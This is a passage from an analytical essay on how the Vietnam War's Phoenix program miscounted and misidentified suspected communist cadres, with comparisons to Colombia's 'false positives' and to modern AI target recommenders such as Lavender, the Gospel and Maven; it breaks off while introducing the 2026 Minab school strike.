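Cooper gives the most direct testimony that the quotas corrupted the records. By his account, superiors imposed quotas for operations as well as neutralizations, so units labeled almost everything they did a Phung Hoang operation, and staff recorded most detainees and most of the dead as VCI. Offices kept the credit for capturing an important member even after his release. Cooper wrote that most centers had little more than cardboard, crayons and maps, and "neutralized" VCI "to their satisfaction". The Americans passed the results on without ever asking what evidence supported an arrest, and they did not learn whether suspects sent up the chain were sentenced or freed.

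The historian Mark Moyar collected similar evidence in *Phoenix and the Birds of Prey*, which the blog post *Vietnam's Kill-Capture Raids* (2011) quotes at length. Moyar found that the allies reported many non-members as VCI, and that they counted many captives as neutralized and then released them soon after. Some went back to the communist underground, though the allies could not tell how many, and each time the police caught one of them again, the total could grow by one. Moyar's evidence is useful partly because he has defended the program against many of the moral charges, so he had no obvious motive to discredit its statistics.

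Reward payments inflated the number of defections. From 1967 to 1969 the South Vietnamese government paid anyone who persuaded a communist to defect. Some people brought in friends or relatives who had never been communists and split the reward with them, and officials took a cut. Moyar reports that in some places Americans thought as many as half of those who came in this way were not Viet Cong. Other people defected in several provinces under different names and collected money each time. The scheme covered guerrillas as well as VCI, so its effect on the Phoenix total is uncertain. It had ended by 1970, so it cannot explain that year's peak of 7,745 VCI defections.

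Some errors made the totals too low. Moyar argues that the CIA probably understated what its Provincial Reconnaissance Units did, to avoid bad publicity. Two advisers told him that the units had killed about two people for every one they captured, a much higher ratio of deaths to captures than the documents show. Rear Admiral Irve LeMoyne recalled capturing 1,000 to 1,200 VCI a month in the Mekong Delta, while the official tables average 941 captures a month for the entire country in 1968 and 710 in 1969. Either the totals omitted many people or local officers counted far more generously than reviewers in Saigon did. LeMoyne was speaking from memory, and generous local counting is the simpler explanation given the reviewers' high rejection rate.

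Rowley (2017), in *The Phoenix with an Eagle's Wings*, argues that most accusations of corruption and mass arrests were inaccurate or exaggerated, and that by 1971 Phoenix had badly damaged the communist political organization. Rowley also points out that the hostile witnesses did not speak for all former advisers, many of whom defended the program. This is a good reason not to treat Cooper's district as typical. But Phoenix could have damaged its enemy and still kept unreliable records, and the evidence of miscounting does not come only from the program's opponents.

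Senior officials had also begun to distrust the numbers, and by December 1970 meeting the quota no longer persuaded even the program's sponsors that it was working. When the CIA discussed Komer's scathing report that month, it observed that disappointment persisted even though Phoenix had met its statistical goals. The 1970 total of 22,341 was the highest of any year. Fighting had died down, which should have made the VCI easier to attack, but the agency could not see a matching improvement.

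### Evidence from Colombia

None of this proves that quotas caused the bad entries. Cooper and Moyar's witnesses believed they did, but every province had a quota during the special campaign, and no one kept an independent count of how many of the people neutralized were really VCI. Colombia's war in the 2000s offers a better test. Soldiers there murdered civilians, dressed or armed the bodies to look like guerrillas, and reported them as killed in combat. Colombians call these victims "false positives", a much narrower use of the term than in statistics.

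*The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020) studied whether rewards for killing guerrillas had encouraged Colombian soldiers to kill civilians and report them as guerrillas. After Álvaro Uribe became president in 2002, the army offered money, holidays, medals and promotion for results. A secret 2005 directive limited rewards for guerrilla leaders but not for ordinary fighters. Units could carry out an operation without prior approval and produce the intelligence to justify it afterwards. One soldier testified that a killing earned his unit 15 days' leave. In one brigade, the commanding colonel set killing goals, and officers who missed them lost their posts. A general who took over the brigade investigated, and its reported killings fell from 181 a year to 60.

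The study's model has a commander divide his effort between killing real guerrillas and staging false ones. Let *r* be the value to him of one more reported guerrilla and *a* the fraction of the credit for a staged killing that he expects to get past the courts. Let *g* and *k* measure how steeply the cost of each kind of effort rises. In the simplest case, in which no civilians die by accident and neither effort makes the other easier or harder, he chooses

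effort against real guerrillas = *r*/*g*

effort on staged killings = *ar*/*k*.

A bigger reward increases both. Better courts reduce *a*, and with it only the staged killings.

This suggests that colonels should respond more strongly to the rewards than generals, because promotion from colonel to general is the hardest step in a Colombian officer's career. The army had nearly tripled in size and had put colonels in charge of brigades that generals would normally have led. Staged killings should also be more common where the courts are weak. The researchers compared 893 municipalities from 2000 to 2010 to see whether staged killings rose more during the reward years, 2003 to 2008, in places with more colonels or worse courts. They measured court quality by the share of complaints against public officials that concerned judicial staff. They controlled for fixed differences between municipalities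 and for events that affected the whole country in a given year.

Staged killings rose more where colonels were in command and where courts were weak. The estimates imply that replacing every colonel with a general would have cut the number of incidents by about 7 percent, and that bringing all courts up to the best standard would have cut it by about 10 percent. Killings of real guerrillas would have changed by at most about 2 percent in either direction. Places with weak courts had no extra deaths of real guerrillas, which is evidence against the explanation that the civilians died by accident in heavier fighting, although this estimate is imprecise.

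The finding about courts is more robust than the one about colonels. When the researchers allowed each municipality its own trend, the estimate for colonels shrank by 30 to 50 percent and remained statistically significant only if they assumed that the rewards had grown stronger each year. Colonels commanded hardly any brigades in 2003 and 2004, the first two years of the rewards, so there was little to compare in those years. Acemoglu and colleagues write that their estimates "do not correspond to causal effects".

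The overall change was much larger than either of these differences. The average municipality had 0.010 incidents a year before 2003, 0.132 during the reward years and 0.007 afterwards. This thirteenfold rise and near-total fall is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rewards applied throughout the country and left no comparison group. The rewards also ended amid a public scandal, when the government was dismissing officers and setting up a special unit to investigate. Incidents in which soldiers killed real guerrillas fell too, by 87 percent after 2008, so some of the fall may reflect less fighting.

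The study was possible because a Jesuit research center had compiled its own record of the victims from press reports and from clergy and other local organizations. Official figures would have been useless because they implied that the government had killed, captured or demobilized more than 50,000 guerrillas between 2002 and 2007, when the guerrillas had about 15,000 members. The Phoenix totals fit similarly poorly with the estimates of VCI strength, but no outside record existed to check them against.

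Applied to Phoenix, the model suggests a different kind of abuse. The rewards for individual officers seem to have been modest. According to the CIA's December 1970 memo, a tour with Phoenix did little for an American officer's career, and Vietnamese province chiefs, who were also military men, preferred work that raised their hamlets' security scores. But cheating took little effort. A Colombian unit had to kill someone to produce a false guerrilla, while a Phoenix office could write a title next to the name of a man who was already dead or in custody, so even a weak incentive could produce a lot of padding. The economist Canice Prendergast, whom Acemoglu and colleagues quote, advises against paying for performance where "a person both diagnoses and cures the problem". The district centers did both, since they decided who was VCI and then reported how many they had removed.

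## Informants, labels on the dead, and how many names were wrong

The district centers could both identify suspected party members and act against them because hardly anyone outside the communist movement could check the identifications. The party did not publish its membership, and its members had every reason to deny belonging.

### Why membership was hard to verify

The CIA briefing book describes two kinds of VCI. "Legal" members carried genuine government identity cards, lived among their neighbors and kept their party work secret. "Illegal" members were open about their allegiance but lived in jungle bases and bunkers protected by mines and troops. The police could easily reach a legal member's house, but nothing about him showed that he belonged to the VCI. Soldiers who fought their way into a base could be fairly sure that the people there were on the communist side, but many would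 be guards or guerrillas, whom the program did not count as VCI.

People's behavior was also a poor guide to whether they belonged to the Viet Cong. Kalyvas, in *A Theory of Irregular War I* (2006), calls this the "identification problem". Insurgents pass as civilians, and their neighbors don't point them out because they sympathize, are afraid or don't know. He illustrates it with the American adviser Stuart Herrington's account of the village of Hiep Hoa. A rice farmer there might attend an antigovernment rally at midnight, watched by a communist cadre, and vote in a government election the next morning, watched by the hamlet chief. The Viet Cong could then report that 90 percent of the villagers supported the revolution, while the village chief reported that more than 95 percent had voted. An informant could truthfully report seeing the farmer at the rally, but the report would be almost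 worthless as evidence that he belonged to the Viet Cong.

VCI were even harder to identify because the definition excluded people whom the communists had forced to help them. Two men could collect the same tax in neighboring hamlets, and only the one who did it willingly would be VCI. An informant could see a man collecting the tax but would seldom know whether he could have refused.

Villagers did not always share the government's view of who was dangerous. Cooper wrote that most farmers feared the armed guerrilla, not the harmless neighbor who hung up Viet Cong flags. If a man had only handed out leaflets, officials sometimes freed him so that his family would not go hungry. So a villager who had no grudge and did not need money had little reason to report a minor cadre.

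### Payments, rewards and grudges

Both governments paid informants through their intelligence services. According to the CIA, payments ranged from nothing, for citizens who acted out of public duty, to large sums for critical information obtained at great risk. The authorities also offered rewards for information leading to the capture of identified VCI. From October 1969 they put up posters with photographs of local suspects and asked the public to help find them. The briefing book mentions "careful restrictions" to ensure accuracy but does not describe them.

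Paying informants by the value of their information encourages them to report important people, and the officer who pays usually cannot tell whether a report is true. Paying on capture doesn't solve this, since a capture proves only that the informant knew where to find the man. False reports were also safer to make, because a real cadre belonged to an organization that killed informers and an innocent farmer did not.

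Informants also had motives other than money. Kalyvas argues in *The Ontology of "Political Violence"* (2003) that armies and civilians jointly produce much of the violence in civil wars. Armies need local knowledge, which villagers can supply, and villagers have quarrels that they could not settle by force without an army. A villager who calls his rival a subversive gives the army a name and gets rid of the rival, and the killing then enters the records as political.

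Kalyvas draws his cases from many wars. In 1942, during the Japanese occupation of the Philippines, assassins killed eight prominent men in Iloilo, and the historian Alfred McCoy traced each killing to prewar election rivalries. In Guatemala, when the army told a militia leader to make an example of local subversives, he chose his victims from a hamlet that was a traditional rival of his own. Kalyvas calls such evidence anecdotal. He picked the cases to show a pattern, so we cannot infer from them how often it occurs.

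A malicious report can also be true. A farmer might denounce a man as a communist tax collector because of a dispute over a field, and the man might really be one. But if the farmer would have denounced him whether or not he was one, the report gives no information about whether he is.

The charges that this happened in Phoenix are mostly general, and the two described here are not firsthand evidence. Readex, a publisher of digitized newspapers, concludes from press coverage and congressional testimony that informants' motives included settling a score, a bribe, provocation, money, and escape from detention or torture, and that all of these were perhaps "endemic". *The Phoenix Murders* (1975), a hostile magazine article published after the communist victory, claims that the victims were at worst political or social enemies of the province chief.

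Cooper did serve in the program, and he wrote that Saigon used it against nationalists who were tired of the war and wanted a coalition government. He linked this to the 1971 presidential election, in which Nguyen Van Thieu ran unopposed. General Duong Van Minh gave Thieu's police apparatus as one reason for withdrawing, and Cooper said that apparatus worked through Phung Hoang. But Cooper names no one the police jailed on a false VCI charge, so his account is better evidence that advisers believed this was happening than of how often it did.

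He also listed bribery, inertia, intimidation and influence as reasons captives went free. If real members can use the party's money and threats to get out, and innocent farmers have neither, the share of innocent people among those still in custody will rise.

Extortion is the least well documented of these abuses. The writer Douglas Valentine (2004), in an extract from his highly critical book on Phoenix, reports that corrupt police extorted money from innocent people caught in dragnets, and that communist double agents prompted the CIA's hired men to arrest opponents of the insurgency. But he is describing the period before 1964, so this is evidence about the police who later supplied Phoenix with information, not about Phoenix itself. The double agents are more worrying than the extortion because they mean the enemy could put names on the list.

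One safeguard against private grudges was to ask someone who knew the suspect. In March 1970 Colby wrote to Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, that a new directive required officials to inform the village chief whenever they arrested someone from his village. Colby admitted in the letter, which is in the White House file *Reply to William Colby's Letter on Phoenix Program* (1970), that officials were still not applying the directive adequately. The directive would have helped a man whose accuser lived elsewhere, but not one who had quarreled with the village chief.

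The only statistical evidence for malicious denunciation in Phoenix is no longer valid. Kalyvas and Kocher found that the database recorded only about 10 percent of the people targeted, and under 3 percent of those killed, as confirmed Viet Cong. Their opinion piece blamed false accusations. But these figures depend on the conversion error that turned missing answers into "No". The database lists 15,438 people as killed, and at most about 1,700 of them could have had a record that included the question about confirmation, so it went unanswered for at least 89 percent of the dead.

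### Three reports, or one report three times

Phoenix's main protection against a lying informant was the rule that an arrest order needed at least three reports from different agencies. Suppose each source wrongly names a given innocent person 5 percent of the time. If the three sources are independent, the chance that all three name him is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0125 percent. If all three reports come from one informant, the chance is still 5 percent, 400 times as high.

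The rule loses much of its value even if repetition is fairly rare. Let *c* be the share of people for whom all three reports come from the same informant. The chance that an innocent person meets the rule is then

*c* × 0.05 + (1 − *c*) × 0.05³.

If *c* is 10 percent, this comes to 0.51 percent, about 41 times the rate for independent sources. The table shows what this would mean in a hypothetical district of 10,000 people with 200 members of the underground, if each source also names a given member half the time.

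| Where the three reports come from | Members who meet the rule | Innocent people who meet it | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent informants | 25 | about 1 | 95% |
| One informant for 10% of people, three for the rest | about 33 | about 50 | 39% |
| One informant for everyone | 100 | 490 | 17% |

The percentages are invented, but the way Phoenix worked made repetition likely. The rule required reports from three agencies, but one informant could sell the same story to more than one of them. The centers existed to make agencies share what they knew, so a police report could easily reappear in a military one. A single interrogation could also supply many names. The defector To Van Xiem gave details of 52 people, and if three agencies had filed his statement separately, all 52 would have had three reports against them.

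Informants can also make the same mistake without copying each other. Three members of one family may share a grudge, and half a village may believe the same rumor.

A strict reading of the rule would have made it harder for an office to meet its monthly quota. In the example, only 25 of the 200 members are named by all three independent informants, while the repeated reports name four times as many members, along with hundreds of innocent people. An officer who insisted on independent sources would have looked less productive than one who did not ask where the reports came from.

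The database records the type of source but not the informant, so we cannot tell how often Phoenix dossiers contained the same report three times. The three-report rule also applied only when officials ordered an arrest in advance, not when soldiers detained people in a sweep or shot at them in an ambush.

### How staff identified the people they counted

Staff who entered a neutralization had to state how they had identified the person. Douglass tabulated the answers for 49,774 people killed, captured or induced to defect. The shares below are calculated from those counts.

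| Source of identification | People | Share | Killed | Captured | Defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent or informer | 16,296 | 33% | 37% | 56% | 7% |
| Confession | 11,633 | 23% | 7% | 42% | 52% |
| Order of battle | 9,942 | 20% | 50% | 41% | 9% |
| Other | 7,249 | 15% | 22% | 31% | 47% |
| Captured document | 4,428 | 9% | 44% | 45% | 11% |

More than half of the identifications came from what an informer or the identified person said. Captured documents were the only clearly physical evidence, and staff cited them for one person in eleven. The "order of battle" was the analysts' chart of who held which post in the communist organization. A match with the chart may have confirmed a man's identity, but someone had already added his name to the chart, perhaps on an informer's word.

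Confessions look like stronger evidence, and about half of them came from defectors, who had little obvious reason to lie once the government had stopped paying the people who brought them in. A captive's confession is harder to judge. The CIA recommended sympathetic questioning and quoted the British counterinsurgency expert Robert Thompson, who advised confronting each new prisoner with the mass of information already on file. Thompson thought this "shocks the truth out of him" better than torture. But a frightened prisoner can learn from the questions what his interrogators believe and agree with it, so his confession may only repeat what an informer told them.

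Roughly 800 people account for the 7 percent of confessions attributed to the dead. Some may have died of wounds after talking or been shot while escaping, and others may have confessed during an earlier arrest. Staff may have recorded another prisoner's confession or entered the wrong code. Guards may also have killed some of these people in custody. The published totals don't distinguish between these possibilities, but researchers looking for unlawful killings in the database could start with these records.

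Staff recorded 12,630 people as specific targets of an operation and 32,467 as not specifically targeted. Applying Douglass's percentages to these counts gives about 5,400 deaths in the first group and 10,000 in the second. So in nearly two-thirds of the killings for which staff recorded this, the forces had not set out to find the person they killed. Some of these people were on a blacklist, but someone still had to identify their bodies.

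### Ranks for the dead

In a passage that *Vietnam's Kill-Capture Raids* quotes, Mark Moyar writes that the South Vietnamese frequently improved their reports by giving high ranks to dead people who had been minor communists or not communists at all. They did the same less often with prisoners and defectors. Jack Harrell, one of Moyar's American witnesses, recalled that few of the people killed or captured were as important as their classification suggested. False ranks were harder to correct for the dead than for prisoners, who could deny them and might convince their interrogators.

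Colby's defense of the program against the charge of murder makes Moyar's finding more troubling. In *Supplementary Remarks by Mr. William E. Colby at the Fund for Peace* (1974), Colby said that regular and paramilitary forces had caused 87 percent of the 20,587 deaths he had reported to Congress, and police and similar forces 12 percent. He concluded that the vast majority had died in firefights, ambushes or other combat. If so, soldiers or local staff labeled most of the dead as VCI after a fight, among bodies that would have included guerrillas and regular troops.

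Under the rules, some soldiers also counted as members of the VCI. The CIA briefing book explains that some communist soldiers held VCI posts. When government forces captured such a man, they were to treat him as a prisoner of war but still report him as a neutralized member of the VCI. An office could therefore count a dead guerrilla as neutralized VCI simply by claiming that he had sat on a village military committee.

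Douglass's tables allow a rough test of Moyar's claim. They give the percentage killed, captured and still at large for each rank and age group, and multiplying these out shows the makeup of the dead, the captives and the defectors. The results are approximate because the percentages are rounded.

| Recorded in the database | Killed | Captured | Defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post in category A (leaders) | 71% | 36% | 54% |
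| Full party member | 42% | 13% | 19% |
| District level or higher | 26% | 23% | 23% |
| Age known | 61% | 97% | 97% |

The dead were twice as likely as the captives to be listed in a category A post and three times as likely to be listed as full party members. One would expect this pattern if staff inflated the ranks of the dead, but also if senior people had armed guards and fought to avoid capture while couriers and supply workers surrendered.

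The third row is evidence against large-scale inflation of the ranks of the dead. An office that inflated ranks to meet its separate goals for senior officials would probably have recorded dead villagers as district officials, but the dead were only slightly more likely than the captives to be recorded at that level. Reviewers may have looked harder at claims to have killed a senior official, or the inflation that Moyar's witnesses remembered may have been worse before July 1970, when the surviving database begins.

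The last row shows how little staff knew about many of the dead. For some 6,000 of them, staff recorded no age, not even a guess, though every suspect in the database has a job in the communist organization. The missing ages do not prove that the jobs are false, since an informer or a chart could have supplied a man's job without his age.

### What the two sides said about mistakes

Colby never offered an error rate. Belair reports that when Colby admitted to "occasional" political assassinations in July 1971, he described 1967 and 1968 as a "wild and unstable period" and said that he and the Vietnamese authorities had since stopped such things. By 1974 he was calling the abuses "few, exceptional, and against policy". Both statements concern deliberate misconduct. Colby kept no count of abuses, and such a count would have left out honest mistakes, such as an officer who ambushed and shot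 a man he mistook for a cadre.

Colby came closer to the question of accuracy in his letter to Kissinger, which answered a memo by the journalist Frances FitzGerald and the political scientist Samuel Popkin. He accepted many of their concerns. In reply to the complaint that Phoenix was not hitting its intended targets, he wrote that 21 percent of those neutralized over the past year had been at district level or above, and that 48 percent had belonged to priority groups such as the security and finance sections. Allowing for overlap, these came to 60 percent of the total. But the percentages came from the ranks and jobs that local staff had reported, so they cannot show whether those reports were correct.

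Two Republican congressmen, Ogden Reid and Paul McCloskey, accused the program of "indiscriminate killings" at the 1971 hearing. Reid also objected to the detentions, saying that no court anywhere would uphold imprisoning a civilian without a trial, a lawyer or any notice of the charges. That objection bears more directly on accuracy, because a suspect who doesn't know what his accuser said can't point out that the accuser has a reason to lie, such as owing him money.

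Rowley describes how historians disagree about Phoenix. Valentine and Alfred McCoy, the historian who studied the killings in Iloilo, condemn it as a campaign of terror or murder and also think it largely failed. Moyar and Gerard DeGroot consider many of the moral charges unfounded or exaggerated, though Moyar is less willing to defend the program's results. Rowley defends both its morality and its results. Historians' judgments of the program don't always match their views about the lists, since Moyar supplied some of the best evidence of false labels.

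Evidence from the communist side suggests that the losses were real. According to the CIA, captured documents and defectors reported that the VCI had shrunk considerably in many areas, with some committees reduced to skeletons, members afraid of exposure and morale poor. They also reported that the essential leadership was relatively intact and that the organization could serve as a base for later expansion. The CIA chose this evidence for a book meant to help Colby, and defectors may have said what the side they had joined wanted to hear. But the reports that the leadership had survived did not help Colby's case, which makes the rest of the evidence more believable.

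Cooper also thought Viet Cong political activity had slowed, but he strongly suspected the communists had decided to lie low. He noted that in their documents they called Phung Hoang's staff "bloody-handed assassins" and urged cadres to fight back, which suggests the program worried them.

Severe communist losses would not prove that the lists were accurate. If half of the 59,565 neutralizations recorded from 1969 through 1971 had been mistakes, the other half would still have been nearly 30,000 people, more than a third of the VCI's estimated strength at the end of 1968. Those losses would have hurt the communists badly, and they would have had little reason to mention in their documents the farmers whom the government had jailed by mistake. Cooper wrote that many of the thousands of political prisoners in South Vietnam might be innocent and many might be hardened Viet Cong leaders, but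 "we just don't know."

### Why the strength estimates do not settle it

In principle, subtraction could give the number of false names. If the people removed were real members, the VCI should have shrunk by the number removed, less any new recruits. The CIA estimated its strength at 80,000 to 100,000 in March 1970, and the US military command estimated it at 65,000 in December 1971. If the rate of neutralizations was steady during 1970, there were about 35,000 between the two dates.

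Let *S* be the strength at the start, *E* the strength at the end and *N* the number of neutralizations. Let *w* be the share of neutralizations that did not remove a real member, *R* the number who joined or returned, *D* the change caused by a new definition, and *L* the members whom the movement lost in ways that Phoenix did not count. Then

*E* = *S* − (1 − *w*)*N* + *R* + *D* − *L*,

which rearranges to

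*wN* + *R* + *D* − *L* = *E* − *S* + *N*.

If the starting strength was 80,000, the right-hand side is 65,000 − 80,000 + 35,000, or 20,000. If it was 100,000, the right-hand side is zero. So recruitment, returns, changed definitions and false counts, minus uncounted losses, must add up to between 0 and 20,000 people.

False counts would make up 57 percent of the neutralizations if they explained all 20,000, but there need not have been any if recruits and returning members explained the whole number. The movement was recruiting, and Colby told Kissinger that most of the people sentenced to detention in the past had been released. A released cadre who went back to work would have counted once as a neutralization and again in the next strength estimate, even if he had been correctly identified.

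Even the 57 percent is not a true upper limit. If the military command's narrower definition left 10,000 people out of the final figure, recruitment, returns and false counts would have to account for between 10,000 and 30,000 people. Uncounted losses would raise that number further. A different starting estimate matters as much. The *Evening Star*, a Washington newspaper reproduced by Readex, reported on December 30, 1969, that intelligence analysts put the infrastructure at about 75,000. Starting from that number in March 1970 would leave 25,000 people to account for.

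The calculation also assumes that analysts made their estimates without using the Phoenix totals. If they lowered their 1971 estimate partly because Phoenix had reported so many neutralizations, any false counts would have helped lower it, and the subtraction would hide the errors it was supposed to find.

By 1973 the South Vietnamese Phung Hoang Committee had the lowest estimate of the enemy's strength, about 50,000. The CIA reported that this estimate rested partly on the firm identification of at least 26,000 members. The committee may therefore have been unable to name nearly half of the people in even this lowest estimate.

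## Machine target recommenders now in use

The Phung Hoang Committee lacked names for many of its enemies, but Israeli intelligence officers say that software in Gaza has given a score to almost every resident. Other targeting software proposes buildings as targets, picks out vehicles in drone video, or combines many kinds of intelligence on one screen. How closely each system resembles a Phoenix list depends mainly on whether anyone could check what it records.

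| System | User | What it proposes | Resemblance to a Phoenix list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender | Israel | People rated as likely militants | Close, since membership is secret and hard to check |
| The Gospel | Israel | Buildings | Partial, and close when the building is a suspect's home |
| Maven's computer vision | United States | Vehicles and other objects in images | Slight, since a person can look at the image |
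| Maven Smart System | United States | Locations, with coordinates and priorities | In its dependence on old records, but not in what it looks for |

### Lavender

Almost everything publicly known about how Lavender works comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham. He published their testimony in *Lavender* (2024), an article in the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine. The Guardian based its own report on the same interviews, so the two articles count as one source.

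By the officers' account, the system used data from the mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Engineers gave it information about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and the model learned which features those people shared. It then looked for the same features in everyone else and rated almost every person from 1 to 100. Abraham took examples of such features, including belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months, from a 2021 book that he attributes to the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency.

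In the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. An officer was supposed to approve each name before a strike, though the officers said that for junior suspects this took seconds and mostly meant confirming that the target was a man.

The Israeli military disputes this account. It said in 2024 that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom its forces could attack. It denied using AI to predict whether someone was a terrorist and said that analysts had to examine every target independently.

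Parts of both accounts could be true. A database can contain a score, and a list that nobody has formally confirmed can still guide strikes. The denial that the army predicts membership is harder to accept. In a 2023 talk at Tel Aviv University, which the Guardian reported in April 2024, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200 described using machine learning to find unknown Hamas members from known ones. He said that people made the final decisions. His talk is good evidence that the unit had the method, but it doesn't establish how the army used Lavender in Gaza.

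Even as the army describes it, as a reference tool, Lavender closely resembles the analysts' "order of battle" chart in Phoenix. That chart was also a reference tool, yet staff often cited it to identify the people they counted, including many of the dead.

### The 90 percent check

Abraham's sources said that Lavender was at first only an aid to analysts. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected. They concluded that it had correctly identified a link to Hamas in 90 percent of cases, and the army then authorized officers to use its lists widely.

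Phoenix's surviving records contain no comparable check. Its reviewers read whatever the field sent them, whereas a random sample can in principle show how often a whole list is wrong. The sample was also large enough to give a useful estimate. If it contained 300 people, its result would fall within about three and a half percentage points of the true figure 19 times out of 20.

The result measures precision, although the officers called it accuracy. If the same precision held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were false positives, or only about one in 600 of the Gazans who were not militants.

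The larger uncertainty is how the staff decided who was a militant. They could compare Lavender's choices only with other intelligence, and some of it may have come from the same phones and contacts that had produced the scores. Suppose that they confirmed every real militant in the sample, but also wrongly confirmed a share *q* of the false positives. If *p* is the true precision, then

share confirmed = *p* + (1 − *p*)*q*.

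A result of 90 percent is then consistent with very different lists.

| False positives that the checkers wrongly confirmed | True precision | Wrongly listed, out of 37,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3,700 |
| Half | 80% | 7,400 |
| Four in five | 50% | 18,500 |

The values of *q* are invented. Checkers may also have rejected real militants about whom the army knew little, in which case precision would have been above 90 percent. Abraham's article does not give the exact size of the sample or describe what evidence the staff required, so there is no way to choose a row.

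The staff's question may also have been too broad. Hamas governed Gaza as well as fighting from it, and a link to Hamas is a looser test than membership of its armed wing. The officers told Abraham that Lavender sometimes flagged militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name, and police and civil defense workers, whose communications resembled those of militants. A checker who accepted any link to Hamas would have counted a civil defense worker as a correct result. Phoenix had the same difficulty separating party cadres from villagers who did jobs for them.

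### The Gospel

The Gospel, called Habsora in Hebrew, is less disputed because the Israeli military has described it publicly. In a November 2023 statement on its website, the military said the system used AI to extract up-to-date intelligence quickly and give an analyst a recommendation. The stated aim was for the machine's recommendation to match a person's identification completely. This defines success as agreement with analysts, so a system that achieved it would repeat any mistakes the analysts usually made.

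The statement did not list the Gospel's inputs. The system recommends buildings and other structures that forces could strike, and the army says an analyst reviews each recommendation. The usual source for figures on its scale is Aviv Kochavi, who led Israel's armed forces until January 2023. He told an Israeli newspaper that the army had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that with its new system it produced 100 a day during the 2021 war and attacked about half of them. Kochavi was describing the output of the army's targeting directorate, which uses the Gospel, and he did not say how many of the targets were mistaken.

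A claim about a building is often easier to check than a claim about a person. If the army says that a house covers a tunnel or stores rockets, soldiers who reach the site can look for them. But Abraham reported in an earlier article, *A Mass Assassination Factory* (2023), that the Gospel also recommended attacks on the homes of suspected Hamas and Islamic Jihad members. Those recommendations have the same problems as a Phoenix list, because the address can be correct even if the man is not a militant, and finding the ruins of his house does not show whether he was one.

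In March 2026, five people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that the Israeli and US militaries were both using Maven, software from the American company Palantir, in the war with Iran (*Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). An Israeli official said Israel had by then carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets. The story does not mention Lavender or the Gospel, so it does not show whether either one supplied targets in Iran.

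### Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017. Google was its first major technology partner but left in 2018 after protests, and the software company Palantir took over. Shabibi (2026) explains in *Maven's dawn* that the name covers two kinds of software. One is computer vision models, trained on drone video and other imagery, that detect objects in new footage. The other is the Maven Smart System, which combines drone, satellite, radar and text feeds in one display for commanders.

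Early computer vision models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10 percent, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson cited in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). It is unclear whether this means that the models missed most objects or that most of their detections were wrong. The figures describe the first generation of models and can't be applied to the ones in use in 2026.

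A correct detection can also lead to a wrongful death. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi recounts that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander ordered an attack on it. The vehicle was carrying a man named Barakat and two friends. Barakat later said they had been on their way home from work at an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

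If Barakat's account is true, the model made no mistake, because there was a vehicle. The mistake was to infer that the people inside were hostile. An analyst can confirm that there is a vehicle by looking at the picture, but deciding whether the people inside are hostile resembles the judgment that Phoenix officers made about a body after a firefight.

The Maven Smart System has a much broader role. During planning for the Iran war, it suggested targets, gave their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The American version ran partly on Anthropic's language model Claude, which processed classified information. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. In March the administration was replacing Claude with rival models after a dispute over Anthropic's ban on using it for fully autonomous weapons and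 mass domestic surveillance.

The software may have discovered less than the word "suggested" implies. The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of thousands of possible enemy sites, each with its own number and an agency responsible for updating the entry. The United States had been preparing targets in Iran for decades, and Israeli intelligence had supplied many others. A system that ranks existing entries and fills in coordinates could produce 1,000 suggestions without finding any new sites. Published accounts do not separate new targets from old ones.

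People still had to approve the targets. Usually, staff nominate a target, legal advisers review it, and a commander, generally of three-star rank, approves it. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces still hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a September hearing told Congress that human approval might not be enough to keep control of such decisions.

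Maven also evaluates strikes afterward. The district centers in Vietnam similarly chose the targets and then reported the results. A later reviewer would want to know whether Maven's evaluation used evidence that its recommendation had not.

The Pentagon argues that these tools lead to better as well as faster decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said in March that they sifted vast amounts of data in seconds, which let commanders "cut through the noise" and make smarter decisions. He also said that people would always decide what to shoot. Palantir told the Intercept and Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, that Maven's technology helped protect civilians in war.

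This is plausible, because a commander who sees a fresh satellite image beside an old report can catch an error that someone with only the report would miss. But Cooper's specific evidence was about time. He said work that had taken hours or days now took seconds, and he gave no error rate from before or after the change.

Even people sympathetic to the technology qualify the claim. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's early AI work, told the Post that the biggest challenge was giving a model current and accurate data. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI copying existing procedures could speed up such errors. He said militaries could ask for features that help prevent civilian harm but rarely do.

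### The school in Minab

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults. Because the United States had used Maven to plan the opening strikes, many people suspected that AI had chosen the school.

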